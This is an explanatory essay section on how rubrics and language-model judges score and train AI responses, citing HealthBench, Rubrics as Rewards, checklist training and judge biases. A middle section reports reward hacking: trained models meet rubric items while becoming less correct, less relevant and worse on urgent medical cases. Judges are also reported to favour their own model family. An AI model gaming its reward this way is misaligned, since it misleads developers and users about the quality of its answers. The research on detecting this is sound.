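The paper recommends that established benchmarks adopt its proposal to state confidence levels, because a new test for made-up facts would have little influence if all the others still rewarded guessing. Changing the benchmarks would not fix the problem with raters. Their guidelines may already rank "I don't know" above a wrong answer, but they can follow that rule only if they have the time, knowledge or tools to recognise that an answer is wrong.

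## Do rubrics and model judges apply the criteria better?

The raters in earlier sections had to keep several criteria in mind at once, and they missed many errors and omissions. Developers have tried to fix this with rubrics and model judges, usually together. A rubric splits the criteria for one prompt into a list of small requirements, so nobody has to remember them. A model judge, a language model used in place of a human rater, then checks each requirement on far more responses than people could read.

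### How a rubric produces a score

Each item in a rubric carries points, positive for something the response should contain and negative for a fault. The judge decides whether each item applies, and the usual score is:

score = points for all items that apply ÷ total of the positive points

Developers often count a result below 0 as 0. The tick-boxes in *HelpSteer3-Preference* are the same for every prompt and have no points, while rubric items can name the exact facts that one prompt needs. Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils at sea level, in Celsius and Fahrenheit, and why it boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. An invented rubric might look like this:

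| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives 100 °C | 3 |
| Gives 212 °F | 3 |
| Explains that air pressure is lower on a mountain | 3 |
| Mentions a practical effect, such as longer cooking times | 1 |
| States something false | −4 |
| Includes a paragraph or more of unrelated material | −2 |

The positive points add up to 10. Five responses would score as follows:

| Response | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
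| Answers all three parts | 3 + 3 + 3 | 0.9 |
| Leaves out Fahrenheit | 3 + 3 | 0.6 |
| Gives 202 °F | 3 + 3 − 4 | 0.2 |
| Answers all three parts and adds a paragraph on the history of thermometers | 3 + 3 + 3 − 2 | 0.7 |
| Leaves out Fahrenheit but adds that pasta takes longer to cook on a mountain | 3 + 3 + 1 | 0.7 |

The error lowers the score more than the omission does because the response loses the points for 212 °F and also gets a penalty. That result depends on who wrote the rubric. Without the item for false statements, the wrong temperature and the missing one would both score 0.6, and without the last item, the paragraph on thermometers would not lower the score. The remark about pasta restores a third of the points lost for the missing temperature, although the user never asked about cooking.

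### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of medical responses, in 2025. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), it contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 physician-written criteria, some of which carry negative points. GPT-4.1 applies the criteria.

To check GPT-4.1's verdicts, OpenAI compared them with physicians' verdicts on 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, such as whether the response makes an emergency referral clear. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts, usually two for each combination of response and criterion.

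The physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a judge that labeled every case "met" would be right just as often. OpenAI therefore used macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 score for a label combines how often the judge is right when it uses that label with the share of cases with that label that it finds. A judge that labeled every case "met" would score 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", giving a macro-F1 of 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) got 0.707 when it repeated the check on a sample.

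By this measure, models agree with individual physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for a newer open model, Gemma-4-31B, and 0.672 for the physicians. But agreement among the physicians is itself fairly low. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and two people who each said "met" at random 77% of the time would disagree on about 35%. Agreement corrected for chance is therefore roughly 0.4, which is no better than the 0.46 for raters who compared whole answers for *WebGPT*. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but asking experts narrow yes-or-no questions did not make them unusually consistent.

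More specific criteria may be easier to apply, because it takes less judgement to see whether a response gives 212 °F than to decide whether a referral is clear enough. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), which has up to 30 rubric items for each Chinese medical case, the model judge's macro-F1 was 0.844 against one group of physicians and 0.808 against another.

Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the causes of disagreement. Few physicians were consistently strict or lenient, and the criterion they were applying explained only 4–7% of the variation in disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer test conversations might reduce disagreement slightly, but these causes explain only about 3% of the variation. They attribute 81.8% of the variation in verdicts to individual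 cases, but that figure includes the ordinary difference between responses that meet a criterion and responses that don't, so it doesn't measure disagreement.

Disagreements over single items can add up. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians judged the same 911 items, and their total scores for a case differed by an average of 0.235 out of a maximum of 1.

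### Training on rubrics

A rubric score can replace the reward model's score in training. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues tried this in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) with about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers and labelled each item essential, important, optional or a pitfall. GPT-4o-mini then judged the responses of a 7-billion-parameter model.

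The researchers compared a weighted sum of separate verdicts with a simpler method, having the judge read the whole rubric and give one score from 1 to 10. The single score worked better overall, beating a judge with no rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a rise from 20 to 26 would count as 30%.

In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. In every row, the judge gave a single score:

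| What the judge had besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Most of the gain over the first row came from giving the judge a good reference answer to compare with. The researchers write that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperformed using the reference answer alone, but the difference was 0.3 points. A rubric based on a reference answer added about 4 points and worked as well as one written by hand.

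HealthBench favors this method because it also uses rubrics, and because GPT-4o-mini both assigned the training rewards and graded the test. The trained model may have partly learned to write what GPT-4o-mini accepts. The gain was much smaller on the multiple-choice questions, which are a more independent check.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used yes-or-no checklists for 130,000 requests from real users in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. To write each checklist, a large model looked at responses of varying quality and listed the ways they could fail. The same model then scored pairs of responses on each item, and small programs helped with things a computer can count. The researchers labeled the response with the higher weighted average "chosen" and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the pairs with direct preference optimization.

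The comparison included two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and the same large model judging without a checklist:

| Source of the preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Model judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
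| Model judge with a checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use general requests. Checklists did better on the first two, but Skywork did slightly better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title is an overstatement. The last two rows are the fairest test of checklists because the same model was the judge in both, and the checklist helped on all four benchmarks. It helped most with conditions on content, such as a request to consider inflation when discussing interest rates. This is what we would expect if checklists make a judge look for every part of a request.

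### Meeting the items but missing the purpose

In early runs, checklists also led the models to sometimes write an overview of a response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added a maximum-weight item to every checklist requiring the response to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways that training with rubrics goes wrong. The judge may give credit for items the response doesn't meet, or it may judge every item correctly while the rubric leaves out something important.

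To measure the first, they trained models with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals they looked at items the model had newly earned credit for and checked how many a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected:

| Judge used in training | Medical prompts | Science prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
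| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but the kinds of mistake were much the same. In about a third of cases, the judge accepted a response that met only some parts of a multi-part item. In another third, it credited something the response never stated. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. Under the boiling water rubric, for example, such a judge would give 3 points to a response that says only that mountains affect boiling.

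A better judge did not fix the second problem. On medical prompts, when the three panel models judged with the rubric, they preferred the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated each quality from 1 to 7, and these were the average changes after training:

| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
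| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a plausible cause, which is that rubrics mostly reward a response for containing something. In a sample of 500 rubrics, 90.2% of the weight did this, and only 8.6% rewarded being correct or avoiding a fault. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer needs, but not every way an answer might ramble or mislead. They didn't test this explanation by changing the weights, and their judges of overall quality were also language models. Still, the explanation fits the medical model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which gained points by writing more but handled urgent cases worse.

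The damage depends on the subject. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also reports comparisons of trained and untrained models by two model judges that were given no rubric. Both judges preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in writing and dialogue. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%. Because two capable judges can differ this much, any result that rests on one of them should be treated with caution. Rubric training also raised the smaller model's average on seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6, so a developer who looked only at benchmark averages would see an improvement.

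Other 2026 studies report similar failures. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a measure of quality not used in training rose and then fell while the rubric score kept rising. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026), Xia, Xu and Shi split rubrics into aspects of quality and found that scores for some fell as the total rose.

The proposed remedies act at different stages. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out random items at each training step, so the list keeps changing. Xia and colleagues compare responses on each aspect separately so that an aspect with many items does not dominate. They also use overall preferences to find aspects that the rubric lacks.

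### What should a judge check?

Asking a judge to check a response claim by claim can hide omissions, although it sounds more careful than asking for a general verdict. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested this on questions with reference answers. A judge labeled each answer as fully supported, partly supported or unsupported by the reference, and a correct but incomplete answer counted as partly supported.

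One of the datasets, ASQA, contains ambiguous questions that need several answers. For each question, the judge saw a copy of the full reference and an answer with only half of the required content. These are the shares of verdicts that were correct:

| What the judge checked | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim in the answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| The whole answer, using a list of criteria | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
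| Each claim in the reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| The claims in both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |

When the two weaker judges checked the answer's own claims, they barely beat the 50% that a judge would score by calling everything fully supported. This check can miss omissions, because every claim in an incomplete answer can be true. Going through the reference works better because it gives the judge a list of what the answer should include, as the checklists did for medical notes in the study by Fox and colleagues. For common misconceptions, where the wrong answer contradicts the reference, checking the answer's claims worked at least as well as a general verdict.

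The best method also depends on what "supported" means. Zhang labelled 60 answers by hand and accepted some that were correct but incomplete, such as one that gave only the date the 13th Amendment was ratified when the reference also covered its passage. Against these labels, the ranking reversed and checking the reference came last for all three judges, because a judge that looks for everything in the reference will penalise an answer for leaving out things the user may not need. The differences were only one to four answers.

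Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AuthTrace*, put omissions and digressions on one scale. Their benchmark asks questions about essays by Chinese writers. The judge receives a list of claims that a good answer should make and gives a score from 0 to 3:

| Score | Required claims | Irrelevant or incorrect material |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | All or nearly all covered | None that matters |
| 2 | Most covered, or nearly all covered with some irrelevant material | Some, without affecting the main point |
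| 1 | Half or fewer covered, or key arguments missing | Enough to get in the way |
| 0 | Almost none covered | A critical error, or so much that nothing useful remains |

A fault in either column can lower the score. The instructions allow one or two sentences of background without lowering the score, but call for a lower score when the irrelevant content is nearly as long as the useful content. This rule is more precise than most guidelines for human raters. The paragraph on the history of thermometers would bring the boiling water answer down to a 2, but a single sentence of it would not lower the score. The judge also labels each claim and describes any irrelevant material, so a developer can see which fault led to a 2.

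One person scored 200 answers on the same scale. The person's scores correlated with the main judge's at 0.78, and the two agreed on whether an answer was broadly right (2 or 3) or wrong (0 or 1) for 82% of the answers. Most disagreements were over whether an answer deserved a 1 or a 2, so partial correctness is hard to grade here too. With only one human scorer, the study can't show how often two people would have disagreed.

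### Do judges match people on each criterion?

*PRIMEAPE*, whose raters judged five criteria separately, makes it possible to see where judges go wrong. Mikhailov and colleagues gave twelve language models the same 2,205 comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. Its macro-F1 appears here on a scale from 0 to 100, next to a baseline that always gives the most common human answer for that language and criterion:

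| Criterion | How often people chose a tie | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 42.7% | 58.5 | 23.0 |
| Naturalness | 38.4% | 40.2 | 26.8 |
| Truthfulness | 72.4% | 53.2 | 29.4 |
| Safety | 94.6% | 46.1 | 39.4 |
| Overall quality | 13.8% | 49.1 | 22.9 |

Gemini matched people best on relevance and worst on naturalness. Its plain accuracy was 68.8%, against 66.0% for the baseline, and the other eleven judges fell below the baseline. They chose a winner far too often where people saw no difference. A reward based on such verdicts would train a model to optimize for differences that people don't notice or don't mind.

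Using several judges didn't help much because they made the same mistakes. The five best judges agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.46) than with people (0.28), and a majority vote among them did slightly worse than Gemini alone. Judging each criterion in a separate request made almost no difference on average, but it lowered macro-F1 by 3 points when the judges also had to give reasons.

The study measured three known biases:

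- **Position.** The judges picked whichever response came first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. Swapping the order left an average of only 64.8% of verdicts unchanged, though the steadiest judges kept about 87%.
- **Length.** Judges chose the longer response 64.9% of the time and people 60.2%. On overall quality, the gap was 9.1 points when one response was at least twice as long as the other, and almost zero when the lengths were similar.
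- **Family.** In nine of twelve tests, judges favoured responses from their own or a related model, by 5 to 11 points more than expected.

A model judge's explanation is a poor guide to whether its verdict is right, because the judge can argue coherently for the wrong choice. When a judge's verdict differed from the human one, people who read only the explanation could still tell which verdict it supported 87% of the time. A developer who checks only that a judge's reasons fit its verdicts would miss these errors.

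One rater labelled each comparison and a second person reviewed it, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be reasonable differences of opinion. The judges all date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

### What people still do

People's main job has moved from judging responses to deciding what a good response contains. For HealthBench, physicians wrote the criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, models wrote most of the criteria, but they did this best when given reference answers, some of which came from experts.

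People can also settle disagreements between raters, as they did for the two physicians in *JHealthBench-L*. The agreed verdicts matched one physician's original verdicts with a macro-F1 of 0.858 and the other's with 0.898, whereas the physicians had matched each other at only 0.756. Agreed verdicts are more useful for testing a model judge than either physician's verdicts alone, because they don't carry over one person's mistakes.

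The third job is checking the judge, which developers have to repeat whenever they switch judges. *EvidenceAgentBench* cites a test in which switching judges changed the pass rates of three of four models by 9 to 22 percentage points. A simple correction won't always work. *MeditronFO*, for example, found that Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on HealthBench's specific criteria but stricter on its general ones.

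Some projects postpone these checks. *EvidenceAgentBench* uses rubrics that its author drafted alone, and it was published before the judges had been compared with physicians.

### Do rubrics remove subjectivity?

Rubrics replace some of a judge's opinion with facts to check. For example, a judge can check whether a response gives 212 °F, and a confident tone won't change the result. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped judges of every size pick the better of two medical answers, and helped small judges most.

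The opposing view is that rubrics only move opinion into the choice of items and their weights. Mahmoud and colleagues' results support this view, since the same three judges reversed their preference when they judged without the rubric. The boiling water rubric supports it too, since reducing the penalty for a false statement from 4 to 1 would raise the score of the response with the wrong temperature from 0.2 to 0.5 without any change to the response.

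The choice of items may matter more than their exact weights. Gunjal and colleagues' model scored 34.9% on HealthBench when trained with only the essential items, 37.2% with all the items, and 38.8% with all the items but no importance labels. These are single results from one small model, so the difference between the last two scores may be chance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* showed that how developers combine the items also matters.

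Both views leave out that the verdicts still depend partly on the rater's opinion. HealthBench's physicians were given the criteria and still disagreed on more than a fifth of cases. Zhang's verdicts differed from the original labels on whether a correct but incomplete answer was "supported", although both used that word.

A rubric makes the decision easier for other people to examine. Anyone who reads the boiling water rubric can see that a false statement loses a response 4 points and argue that the penalty should be larger. They couldn't do that with a record showing only that one response beat another. Even with a published rubric, people can challenge only part of the decision, because the model judge that applies it may be strict or lenient in ways that its developers haven't measured.
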